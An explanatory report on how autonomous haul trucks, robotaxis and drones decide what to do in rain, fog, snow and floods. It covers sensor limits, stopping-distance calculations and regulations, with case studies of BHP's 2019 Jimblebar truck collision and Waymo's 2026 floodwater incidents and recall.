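# How reliably autonomous trucks, cars and delivery drones make decisions in severe weather and other unexpected conditions

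## What an autonomous vehicle has to decide in bad weather

An autonomous vehicle is a truck, car or aircraft that travels without a person at the controls. Companies use them to haul ore in mines, carry passengers in cities, move freight along highways and deliver small parcels by air. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive a road vehicle its automated driving system.

Rain, fog and snow shorten the distance at which a vehicle's sensors can detect a pedestrian or a stopped car. Water, snow and ice on the road also reduce the tyres' grip, so the vehicle needs more room to stop. Wind pushes a drone off its path, and resisting it uses up battery power.

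Operating an autonomous vehicle in bad weather involves three decisions: whether to start the trip, how to drive or fly during it, and when to end it early. Software makes some of these decisions, and people in a control room make others.

### From sensor to brake

A driving system first senses its surroundings, then plans, then controls the vehicle. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of surrounding objects, with a position and speed for each, while other software estimates the vehicle's own position and motion. The planner uses both to choose a path and speed. A controller then converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into motor speeds on a drone. The system repeats this cycle several times a second with new measurements.

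The planner relies entirely on the output of the software that runs before it. If ice on a lidar's window blocks part of the laser light, the planner receives a shorter list of objects, which looks much like the list it would receive on an empty road. A system therefore needs separate information about how well its sensors are working.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how a problem passes along this chain, using terms from ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as the ice on the window. An error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, such as the points missing from the lidar scan. A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour, as when the vehicle does not brake for a stopped car. A fault does not always lead to a failure, since the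 radar may still detect the car.

Weather fits these terms awkwardly, because fog is not a defect in a camera. Possenti and colleagues place it under a different standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance. A vehicle can crash in fog with every component working, and a self-test that checks only for broken parts would not detect a problem.

### Sensors in rain, fog, snow and spray

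Cameras depend on visible light. Fog lowers image contrast and makes edges harder to recognise, while rain and snow make brightness fluctuate and hide parts of the scene, according to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). Moisture from fog can also condense on the lens, and a layer of snow or ice can block the camera's view completely.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but droplets and snowflakes scatter its pulses. Some of the light never returns, which shortens the sensor's range and leaves fewer points in the scan. Some reflects off droplets and returns early, which adds points where there is no solid object. Spray from other vehicles has the same effects and can continue after the rain has stopped. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) summarises tests by Shearman and colleagues, who drove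 vehicles over a wetted road and recorded the plume from the roadside and from vehicles following behind. In those tests, lidar lost more signal and picked up more clutter than radar.

Radar copes best with bad weather, though how well depends on the measure. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* describes the signal that rain reflects back to 77 GHz car radar as almost negligible compared with lidar. Trucking Dive, a trade publication, cites a study in which severe rain cut radar's detection range by up to 55%. Both findings can hold, because 55% is an upper figure for severe rain and reflection is only one way rain interferes. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, also lists signal loss along the path. One weakness of radar itself is that its waves can reflect off several surfaces before they return, which produces "ghost" targets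 and false obstacles.

*RADIATE* (2020), which presents radar, lidar and camera data from bad-weather driving, also found that heavy snowfall could block the sensors within three minutes. A vehicle that passes inspection at the depot may therefore have blocked sensors before it reaches the highway. Waymo, a robotaxi company, told Trucking Dive that it uses wipers and nozzles to keep its sensors clear.

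Developers combine the three types of sensor so that one can cover for another. This helps with driving but can complicate the decision to slow down or stop. Possenti and colleagues point out that combining sensors masks a degraded sensor without necessarily identifying it. The list of detected objects may still look normal when it comes from one working sensor instead of three, so the planner gets no signal to leave a larger margin.

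### Grip, stopping distance and speed

The friction coefficient, written μ, is the share of a vehicle's weight that its tyres can turn into braking or cornering force. On dry asphalt it is about 0.7. Water lubricates the contact between tyre and road, and at high speed a tyre can ride up on a film of it and lose almost all its grip (aquaplaning). Snow shears under the tyre, and ice gives it very little to grip. On these surfaces μ can drop to 0.2 or lower. Braking and cornering draw on the same limited force, so a truck that brakes in a bend has less left for steering.

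Stopping distance has two parts. During the response time t, the system detects the hazard, plans, and builds up brake pressure, and the vehicle covers a distance of vt at its original speed v. After that, the brakes have to remove the vehicle's kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass. The largest force available is μmg, with g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). Force multiplied by distance must equal the energy, so the braking distance is v²/(2μg). The mass cancels out. The total is:

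d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The more useful calculation for a planner runs in the opposite direction. Visibility distance, D, is how far ahead the system can reliably detect what matters for driving. Setting d equal to D and solving for v gives the highest speed that still allows a stop in time:

v = μg(√(t² + 2D/(μg)) − t)

The table shows the results of both formulas for a truck with a one-second response time. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), the truck covers about 29 m before the brakes act.

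| μ | Typical surface | Stopping distance from 65 mph | Highest speed for a stop within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Dry asphalt | 91 m | 31 m/s (69 mph) |
| 0.4 | Wet asphalt | 137 m | 24 m/s (54 mph) |
| 0.2 | Snow or ice | 244 m | 18 m/s (40 mph) |

With 100 m of visibility, 65 mph is acceptable on the dry road but far too fast on the other two. Halving visibility to 50 m on the wet road lowers the highest safe speed by only a third, to about 16 m/s (36 mph), because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

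A wrong value for μ can do as much harm as a missed obstacle. Suppose the software assumes 0.7 on a road where the true value is 0.2, again with 100 m of visibility. At 65 mph it calculates a stopping distance of 91 m, so it does not slow the truck. When an obstacle appears at 100 m, the truck brakes as hard as the ice allows and still hits it at about 24 m/s (53 mph). The value is difficult to correct in advance because a tyre's grip limit is hard to estimate until braking or cornering brings the tyre close to it.

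These values are simplified because the formula assumes a level road, constant grip and brakes that use all the available friction at once, which heavy-truck brakes may not do. Under a 2009 rule from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, most new truck tractors must stop from 60 mph within 250 feet when fully loaded, an average deceleration of about 0.48 g. The test surface has a peak friction coefficient of 0.9, according to a 1995 text of the procedure on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, so a truck can meet the rule using only around half of the available grip. A truck that just met the standard would need roughly 118 m to stop from 65 mph on a dry road, instead of 91 m. On snow or ice, grip falls well below what the brakes can deliver, so friction again limits how quickly the truck can stop.

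### Who makes the three decisions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, separates driving from the decision to travel. Driving covers the real-time work of steering, braking, monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres, but not deciding "whether, when, and where to travel". A driving system can therefore drive very well without having any part in the decision to set out. In a driverless fleet, a dispatcher (who may rely on software) checks that each vehicle is ready and puts it into service. The dispatcher has to work from a forecast, but has a great advantage over the vehicle's planner because a vehicle that has not left yet can wait without blocking anyone's way.

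An autonomous vehicle's operating limits apply both to the decision to set out and to the decisions that follow. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the conditions in which a system may work, such as certain roads, weather, times of day and speeds. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on a fixed route. A draft United Nations regulation required manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which their systems operate, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation relies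 on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Unlike a fixed route, the weather can change during a trip and exceed the vehicle's operating limits. SAE International accepts that a brief change does not always count as leaving those limits, and it leaves the system to determine when the change is serious enough to act on. In one example, a highway system that requires visible lane lines continues through a short stretch where they are obscured, using its map and the vehicle ahead, but hands over to a human when a longer stretch follows. Guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* sets a test that sounds stricter, requiring developers to show that the vehicle detects when its conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. This is difficult in a storm because the weather makes visibility and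 grip harder to measure just when the system needs to measure them.

During a trip, the US federal rule *Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*, published in the eCFR, requires trucks to slow down when snow, ice, fog, rain or similar conditions harm visibility or traction. If conditions become "sufficiently dangerous", the truck must stop operating until it can continue safely. The rule sets no numerical thresholds, so a human driver has to use judgement, while software needs a figure or a model that produces one. Daniel Goff, head of policy at the truck developer Kodiak Robotics, described this as an advantage, telling Trucking Dive that an autonomous truck can decide to stop driving "based on data, not instinct". That is true as long as the data include a fair estimate of what the sensors are missing.

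A vehicle that cannot or should not continue needs to reach a safe stop, called a minimal risk condition. If no human is on standby, it must be able to do this by itself. SAE International allows for several versions, from halting in the current lane to parking on the shoulder or returning to the depot. A truck that halts in a highway lane in fog avoids driving into something but risks being hit by another vehicle. The US truck rule lets a driver continue to the nearest safe point if stopping at once would put passengers in more danger. A drone has fewer options because it needs power to stay in the air. It can land where it is, fly to another site or turn back, and all of these depend on a correct estimate of its height and position.

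Some vehicles can also ask for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question or confirms a plan while the system still does the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Remote assistance needs a working data link and enough people to answer requests, and a storm can strain both.

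### Four kinds of error

Autonomous vehicles make bad decisions in bad weather for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In the simplest case, the vehicle fails to detect the hazard, as when a camera misses a grey car in fog. Better sensors or a lower speed may help.

Sometimes the system detects a hazard but responds wrongly. For example, a car might identify a fallen branch and swerve around it on ice, when braking in a straight line would have been safer. The fault lies in the planner or in the decision to let the car operate on ice, so more sensitive sensors would not fix it.

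A system's estimate of the vehicle's own position, speed, height or available grip can also be wrong. If a truck's wheels lock on ice, a speed estimate based on wheel rotation drops to zero while the truck is still sliding. The usual safeguard is a second measurement that does not depend on the wheels, such as satellite positioning. In the earlier calculation, the truck's assumed μ of 0.7 was a wrong estimate of grip.

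A vehicle may also stop needlessly, for an empty bag or a false radar detection. Such a stop can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision, so stopping is not always the safer choice. The software must set how much evidence it needs before it treats a cluster of sensor points as a solid object. Raising that threshold in heavy snow reduces stops for snowflakes but makes the vehicle more likely to miss a real object. Reducing both errors at once requires better information.

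The outcome alone rarely shows which error occurred. A truck that hits a stopped car may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it in time but overestimated its tires' grip on the road. To tell which happened, investigators need a record of what the sensors measured, what the software calculated and what commands it sent.

### Testing decisions before they matter

Researchers test planners in two main ways. An open-loop test compares a planned path with a recorded one, without letting the plan change what happens next. Suppose that in a recording, a human driver slowed to 18 m/s in fog, and the planner proposes 22 m/s. The test records the difference and moves on to the next recorded moment, with the car back at the human's speed. It therefore doesn't show whether the car would have stopped in time at 22 m/s.

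In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the situation it faces next. If the planner chooses 22 m/s, the car arrives sooner and has less room to brake, and small errors can build up into a crash. This comes much closer to testing whether the vehicle would drive safely, but the weather has to be simulated on a computer or produced on a test track. Jtown, one of several tracks that *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* lists, provides artificial rain and fog along with controlled sunlight and street lighting. How reliable the results are depends on how closely the artificial weather matches real weather.

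The main advantage of open-loop tests is that they can use recordings of real weather, but these recordings are not easy to get. The *RADIATE* team found fog hard to predict and recorded it when the opportunity arose. A good open-loop score shows that a planner's choices resemble the recorded driver's in the recorded conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the planner would avoid a crash.

The first four of the nine cases are failures involving mining trucks, robotaxis and delivery drones. The next two are commercial operations, one with drones and one with trucks, that treat weather as a limit. The last three are experiments that measure decisions in bad weather or try to improve them.

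## Two driverless mining trucks collide after sudden rain

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks owned by the mining company BHP collided on a wet road at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. BHP had used only driverless trucks to haul ore there since November 2017. Haulage suits automation because trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled area, according to the trade magazine MINE. BHP controlled who entered that area and how its roads were built, but the trucks were still exposed to rain.

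A driverless haul truck follows a lane assigned by the mine's control system and brakes if it strays outside. People supervise the trucks from control rooms, some at the mines and some in Perth, the state capital. They can lower the speed limit on a stretch of road by setting a speed zone.

### The collision

Andrew Chaplyn, director of mines safety at the state regulator, described the collision in ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*. As a fast-moving storm crossed the mine, an unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The unloaded truck was travelling at about 14 km/h at impact and the loaded truck at about 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Chaplyn did not give the unloaded truck's speed when it began to slide, which may well have been higher.

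*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, reproduces the regulator's incident database entry. The entry also records that heavy rain fell before the collision and that the mine suspended driverless operations afterwards. BHP restarted work within hours and said that rain had damaged the road surface, according to Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara*.

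### The speed restriction that BHP did not apply

BHP had procedures for restricting speed, but told the regulator that it had not applied them to the driverless fleet because the storm came so suddenly. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* printed the same statement under a heading that suggests driverless trucks had no wet-weather restriction at all. BHP's explanation suggests instead that a procedure existed but staff did not use it in time, since a sudden storm would not explain why one was missing.

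Without the restriction, the trucks still had the speed limits meant for a dry road. This matters less when people drive the trucks, because a posted limit is the maximum for ideal conditions and drivers should slow down when conditions get worse, according to the state's current code of practice, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). A driverless truck has nobody on board to make that adjustment, so it continues at the dry-road speed unless its software slows it down or someone in the control room changes the limit.

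The error is more serious on a ramp. The code's formula for stopping distance subtracts the gradient from the friction factor on a descent, because part of the grip only counteracts gravity. At the code's friction factor of 0.47 for a good, dry road, a truck braking from 40 km/h on a 10% descent needs about 17 m to stop. If rain lowered the factor to 0.2 (an illustrative value), it would need 63 m. Both figures exclude the distance the truck covers before the brakes take hold.

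### What a truck does when it starts to slip

The regulator's database, which covers January 2010 to May 2021, contains ten incidents in which driverless trucks lost traction on wet roads. Some of the summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce describe in detail how the trucks responded.

In July 2017, an unloaded truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. It then crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and slid to a stop against a windrow, the bank of earth beside a mine road. The sequence took nine seconds. The initial investigation found that someone had put too much water on the ramp, and an engineering analysis of the truck's data concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

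In February 2016, a truck approaching an excavator also slipped on a recently watered road. It left its lane, steered back and stayed in it for about 45 m before crossing the edge again. It then braked heavily, slid another 20 m and stopped about 4 m outside the lane. In May 2018, a third truck slid down a wet ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side when it reached a dry patch.

In the 2016 and 2017 cases, the truck responded to a loss of traction by braking. Braking is a sensible response to almost any fault on a dry road, but on a slippery road it leaves too little grip for steering, so an emergency stop can carry the truck further out of its lane. To avoid this, the truck has to slow down before it reaches the slippery section, which requires information about the road ahead.

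Unnecessary stops also become more dangerous on wet roads. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote an analysis of incidents at Jimblebar in which trucks stopped immediately after losing their network connection, and frequently left their lanes as a result. Other trucks slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. The system could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a truck might brake hard for something it could safely have hit.

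### Truck, control room or division of work

Neither BHP nor Chaplyn mentioned a malfunction in the truck. The problem was a design limitation, because driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect that a road was wet. They relied on traction control and on people to set speed zones, according to the analysis that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote. The truck was therefore relying on a dry-road speed limit, which assumed more grip than the road had during the storm.

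The control room was able to correct it. Chaplyn told ATN that operators of these systems must be competent and make sound decisions, and that verifying local conditions is critical. This puts some of the responsibility on BHP's staff. However, people in a control room do not feel a truck slide, and those in Perth do not see the rain at the mine. According to AMSJ, regulators are concerned that people watching remotely may misunderstand a situation or have too much information to monitor at once.

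The division of work seems to be the best explanation for the collision. Before automation, drivers could see the rain and slow down without waiting for an instruction, and they warned one another about bad stretches of road. After BHP removed the drivers, staff further from the road had to set a restriction before any truck slowed down. BHP's own explanation supports this view. If a storm can arrive faster than staff can apply the restriction, the procedure will fail in the storms that give the least warning.

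Unlike individual drivers, a control room can slow many trucks at once. To do so in a sudden storm, a mine would need a trigger that does not depend on someone noticing the rain, such as a rule that lowers every truck's speed limit as soon as one truck detects wheel slip. Such a rule would sometimes slow the fleet unnecessarily and reduce production.

Automation may not be to blame, since a human driver might have slid in the same storm. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it is not known whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than manned ones, but they think an experienced, alert driver would probably have noticed the state of the road and responded.

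### The regulator's response and the 2015 code

The regulator asked the mine what temporary controls it had introduced and issued an improvement notice, a formal instruction to correct a safety problem. The notice was meant to keep adequate controls in place until the regulator finished its investigation and reviewed the mine's working procedures.

The guidance in force at the time was *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the regulator's predecessor, the Department of Mines and Petroleum. The code gives "cease operations during adverse weather" as an example of avoiding a risk, but it doesn't define adverse weather or say who should decide that it has begun. Mining Technology reported that the code gave no other guidance on heavy rain. That is nearly right, although the code also suggests lower speeds to limit the consequences of an accident.

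An appendix to the code lists possible risks, including driverless equipment that slides or skids and equipment that strays into the path of another vehicle. BHP therefore had a warning about the hazard, but had to work out for itself when to slow the trucks.

Two other parts of the code fit the Jimblebar case poorly. The code requires mines to report a truck that fails to change speed when commanded, but at Jimblebar nobody gave the command. It also excludes remote operations centres, even though people in Perth were helping to control driverless fleets by 2019.

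### How typical the collision was

Todd Pascoe's PhD thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was the first study of its kind. It compared the causes of safety incidents with the experiences of mineworkers who dealt with the driverless system. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's summary of a later paper by Pascoe and two co-authors, loss of traction on wet roads accounted for 27% of driverless-truck incidents at Jimblebar from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year.

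Those records end before the collision, so wet roads were already a familiar problem at the mine, and the accident's cause was more predictable than BHP's emphasis on a sudden storm suggests. But only two of the ten wet-road incidents in the state database ended with one driverless truck hitting another. The second was in February 2020, when a truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp after rain.

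Wet roads also account for a smaller share of driverless-truck incidents in the state database, ten of 53, or 19%. The difference is not surprising, because the Jimblebar records include minor events that the mine did not have to report. Both sources include incidents on roads that water trucks had wetted to control dust, as in the 2016 and 2017 slides. A rain gauge would not have detected the water in those two cases, so a mine that slows its trucks only when it rains will not slow them on roads wetted only by water trucks.

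It is harder to say whether driverless trucks are safer overall. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the incident rate at Jimblebar fell from 590 to 51 per million hours as the mine automated. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine over the same financial years and found a much smaller difference. Manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks 866, about 11% fewer. The two sets of figures are probably based on different ways of counting hours or incidents, and neither is reliable enough to support a precise claim.

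Collision and near-miss figures are clearer evidence for automation. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents with driverless trucks at Jimblebar than at its mines without them. Rio Tinto, another mining company, recorded about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. These are the companies' own comparisons, and the mines may differ in other ways, but the figures make it hard to argue from the Jimblebar collision that driverless haulage is more dangerous in general.

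Automation clearly changed the type of hazard. Pascoe and colleagues found that for manned trucks the most common hazard was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. The remaining danger is greatest where manned and driverless vehicles mix. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 m from a driverless truck, which detected it and stopped. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake, and warn that the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could kill someone.

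### Western Australian guidance in 2026

The current code of practice for mine roads, which the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published in August 2026, is more specific about rain. It advises each mine to write procedures for heavy rain, lightning and fog, which can include stopping some or all vehicles, lowering speeds and closing areas. Mines should also set out how staff report bad conditions, inspect the roads afterwards and reopen them. These procedures are advisory, but according to the code, the law requires someone to assess whether work can continue safely when the weather deteriorates. The section on weather doesn't set a rainfall figure at which trucks have to slow down.

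The code also requires mines to set the distance between vehicles for the worst case, which is a fully loaded truck with bald tyres travelling downhill at maximum speed on a slippery road. That distance gives some protection even if nobody notices the rain. It would help most in a collision like the one in February 2020, where one truck hit another from behind, and less when a truck slides sideways into another lane.

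Under the code, companies using driverless equipment should consider the risk that overwatered roads will lead to loss of traction, emergency braking and loss of control. The 2017 incident closely matches this sequence. The code does not specify how a truck should detect slip, or whether software or a person should then slow the rest of the fleet. European researchers have tried to automate the prediction of grip before a road vehicle reaches a slippery section.

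The 2026 code refers mines to the 2015 code for further detail on driverless equipment. The 2015 code, still available on WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* page, excludes remote operations centres, although driverless fleets are now normal in the Pilbara. MINE reported in August 2026 that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks there are autonomous. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025.

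## Waymo cars that slowed for floodwater and then drove in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, slowed for floodwater and then drove in. Nobody was hurt. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several US cities. Its car had detected the water, whereas the driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect a wet road.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

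The radio station WMMO (2026) reported that San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day. The car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the water washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Fox 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in the city and was still trying to recover the car the next evening.

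Waymo then filed a software recall, a formal notice to a safety regulator of a defect that the company fixes by changing the software. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It defined the defect as a risk that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

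The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The cars share their driving software, so any of them could have driven into the same floodwater.

Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the flood, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The letter gives 1 May as the date of Waymo's report, while the published form gives 6 May.

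The car detected the hazard and responded wrongly, but the cause field on the form is blank. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow, in which case better depth estimates would help. Alternatively, it may have detected that the water could be deep but given more weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. Fixing that would require a change to the rule for stopping.

### Why slowing down was not enough

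Slowing down was a sensible first step because it lets a car get closer to the water before deciding whether to stop. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a car on a wet road (μ = 0.4) with a one-second response time needs about 59 m to stop from 40 mph but only 19 m from 20 mph. Slowing only helps if the car then stops, or detects on the way that the water is shallow.

It is hard to judge the depth of floodwater from an approaching car. A camera records the surface, and muddy water hides the road beneath. Lidar pulses that strike water at a low angle mostly bounce away from the sensor, and car radar does not measure the depth either. A shallow puddle and a deep, flooded dip can therefore look much the same.

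If the software has a detailed map of the road's height and can locate the water's edge, it can estimate the depth by assuming that the water's surface is level. But the surface of fast-flowing water may not be level, and the flood may have washed away part of the road.

Once a car is in deep water, its speed on entry makes little difference to whether it keeps its grip. Water that rises above the underside of the floor supports some of the car's weight, so the tyres grip less. For example, a 2,200 kg car with a watertight floor of 9 m² displaces 1.8 m³ of water, or 1,800 kg, when the water is 20 cm above that level. The tyres then carry only 400 kg. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, they can resist a sideways force of about 1,600 N. A current of 2 m/s, roughly the pace of a slow jog, would push on the submerged side with nearly 1,900 N (assuming a drag coefficient of 1), so the car would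 slide. At about 24 cm it would float.

### When to stop

Since the car cannot measure the depth reliably, it has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss if the car drives into deep water, and C the cost of stopping. Driving on costs roughly nothing if the water is shallow and L if it is deep, so the expected cost is pL. Stopping costs C either way. The car should stop if:

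pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Suppose, for illustration, that driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping. The car should then stop whenever the probability of deep water is above 0.1%. If the software estimates a 98% chance that the water is shallow, the car should still stop, because the remaining 2% chance of deep water is 20 times the threshold.

Driving in slowly is a third option, and it works well when the harm depends on speed, as with aquaplaning. In deep water, slowing down barely reduces L, so the expected loss is still close to pL.

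The threshold also depends on the road. A stationary car on a fast road is more likely to cause a serious rear-end collision, which raises C. If C were ten times as large and L stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 1%. This might explain why Waymo's defect concerned higher-speed roads, although the recall form doesn't give a reason. Passengers lower the threshold because they raise L.

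### The Austin car and needless stops

In early May 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at standing water that human drivers were crossing, and blocked traffic. The recall form describes new limits on when and where the cars operate but no change in how they respond to water, so it is not evidence that Waymo had overcorrected after San Antonio.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose a fleet meets standing water 11,100 times. The software estimates the chance that the water is too deep at 0.01% in 10,000 of these cases, 0.5% in 1,000 and 20% in the other 100. If its estimates are correct on average, the water is too deep in 1 case in the first group, 5 in the second and 20 in the third. The table assigns 1 penalty point to each stop and 1,000 to each drive into deep water.

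| Stop if the chance of deep water is above | Total stops | Needless stops | Drives into deep water | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 6 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 1,075 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 0% (always stop) | 11,100 | 11,074 | 0 | 11,100 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.1% prevents five drives into deep water but adds 995 needless stops. The 0.1% threshold is still the cheapest of the three settings, even though the cars stop needlessly 43 times for every deep flood they avoid. A stop like the one in Austin may therefore be the right decision given the information the car had, even if it looks foolish to the drivers behind.

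Observing other drivers can help reduce both errors. Suppose the software starts with a 0.5% chance of deep water and then detects a car crossing safely. If a car would cross safely 99% of the time in shallow water and 10% of the time in deep water, the chance of deep water falls to about 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so the robotaxi could follow.

That inference has limits, because a pickup truck can cross water that would float a small car, and people misjudge floods too. During a storm in San Francisco that November, firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, an article for the local news site SFist.

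### The interim remedy

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all the affected cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In a statement printed by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo said this included limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the remedy as a software update to address the issue. That is slightly misleading, because the recall documents describe a change that makes cars less likely to encounter floodwater but mention no change in how they respond to it.

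Waymo had already paused service in San Francisco on 25 December 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

NHTSA's letter of 11 May listed the final remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. There was still no public sign of that report in late November, seven months after the flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo had meanwhile reported on a separate recall over construction zones by 2 July.

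### Atlanta: flooding before the alert

The interim limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced them, when an empty car became stuck in floodwater during a sudden downpour. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported Waymo's statement that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo car in water almost up to its headlights.

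At least one car had a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC. Her commute normally takes 20 minutes but took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Knudsen told a television station the car got past one pool of water but slowed less than she expected before it hit a second. She also said the second pool was not incredibly deep, so driving into it may not have been a mistake. The empty car is stronger evidence that the flooding problem remained.

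Waymo's explanation resembles BHP's after the Jimblebar collision, since in both cases a storm arrived before anyone had applied the restriction meant for it. Weather limits and map changes protect a car only if someone forecasts the rain or already knows that the road floods. Without either, safety depends on the car's own decision when it reaches the water, and by Waymo's account the interim remedy had not changed how the car makes that decision.

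A limit based on weather would not help in a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. AJC also asked Waymo how a car would respond to such a flood, and Waymo did not answer.

After pausing service in Atlanta, Waymo also paused it in Austin, Dallas and Houston because severe weather was forecast, while San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Claims Journal (2026). AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reported that service had resumed in all the paused cities by the end of May.

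Pausing service across a city applies the stopping rule to the whole fleet there, which protects every car but also cancels trips on roads that would have stayed dry. In the Transport Topics article *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, called a pause responsible in the short term. But he said that in the long term a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

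### San Francisco: cars that stopped in the way

Waymo had more warning in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. The company tracked the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars in service, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city centre received 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain, close to its average for all of November.

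At about 10:20 that morning, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann reports that it blocked one of the few passable lanes, and the woman who filmed it said that this lane had the shallowest water. Another passenger, Edward Frazer, had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half. His car had pulled over about ten times when it reached flooded streets, and he could no longer reach customer support.

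Waymo paused the service shortly after 11 a.m., which prevented new trips but did not move cars that were already stuck. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded on flooded streets, according to Infobae. At one flooded junction, staff took half an hour to move a passenger's car remotely into the right-hand lane. The pause probably reduced the number of blockages by leaving fewer cars on the road, but each remaining car still had to decide what to do when it reached floodwater.

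The Oak Street stop looks like the Austin error, but it did more harm because other drivers had few open lanes. A fixed value for C would not account for the fact that stopping in a quiet side street does little harm, while stopping in the last usable lane of a flooded road can delay an ambulance. A better planner would turn round or look for a place to pull over before it reached the water.

Waymo may not have made its cars more cautious since April. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, and these stops were on city streets, where the software may always have been more likely to stop. Some of the San Francisco cars may also have driven into water and become stuck. Infobae describes one as disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, which would be closer to the San Antonio error.

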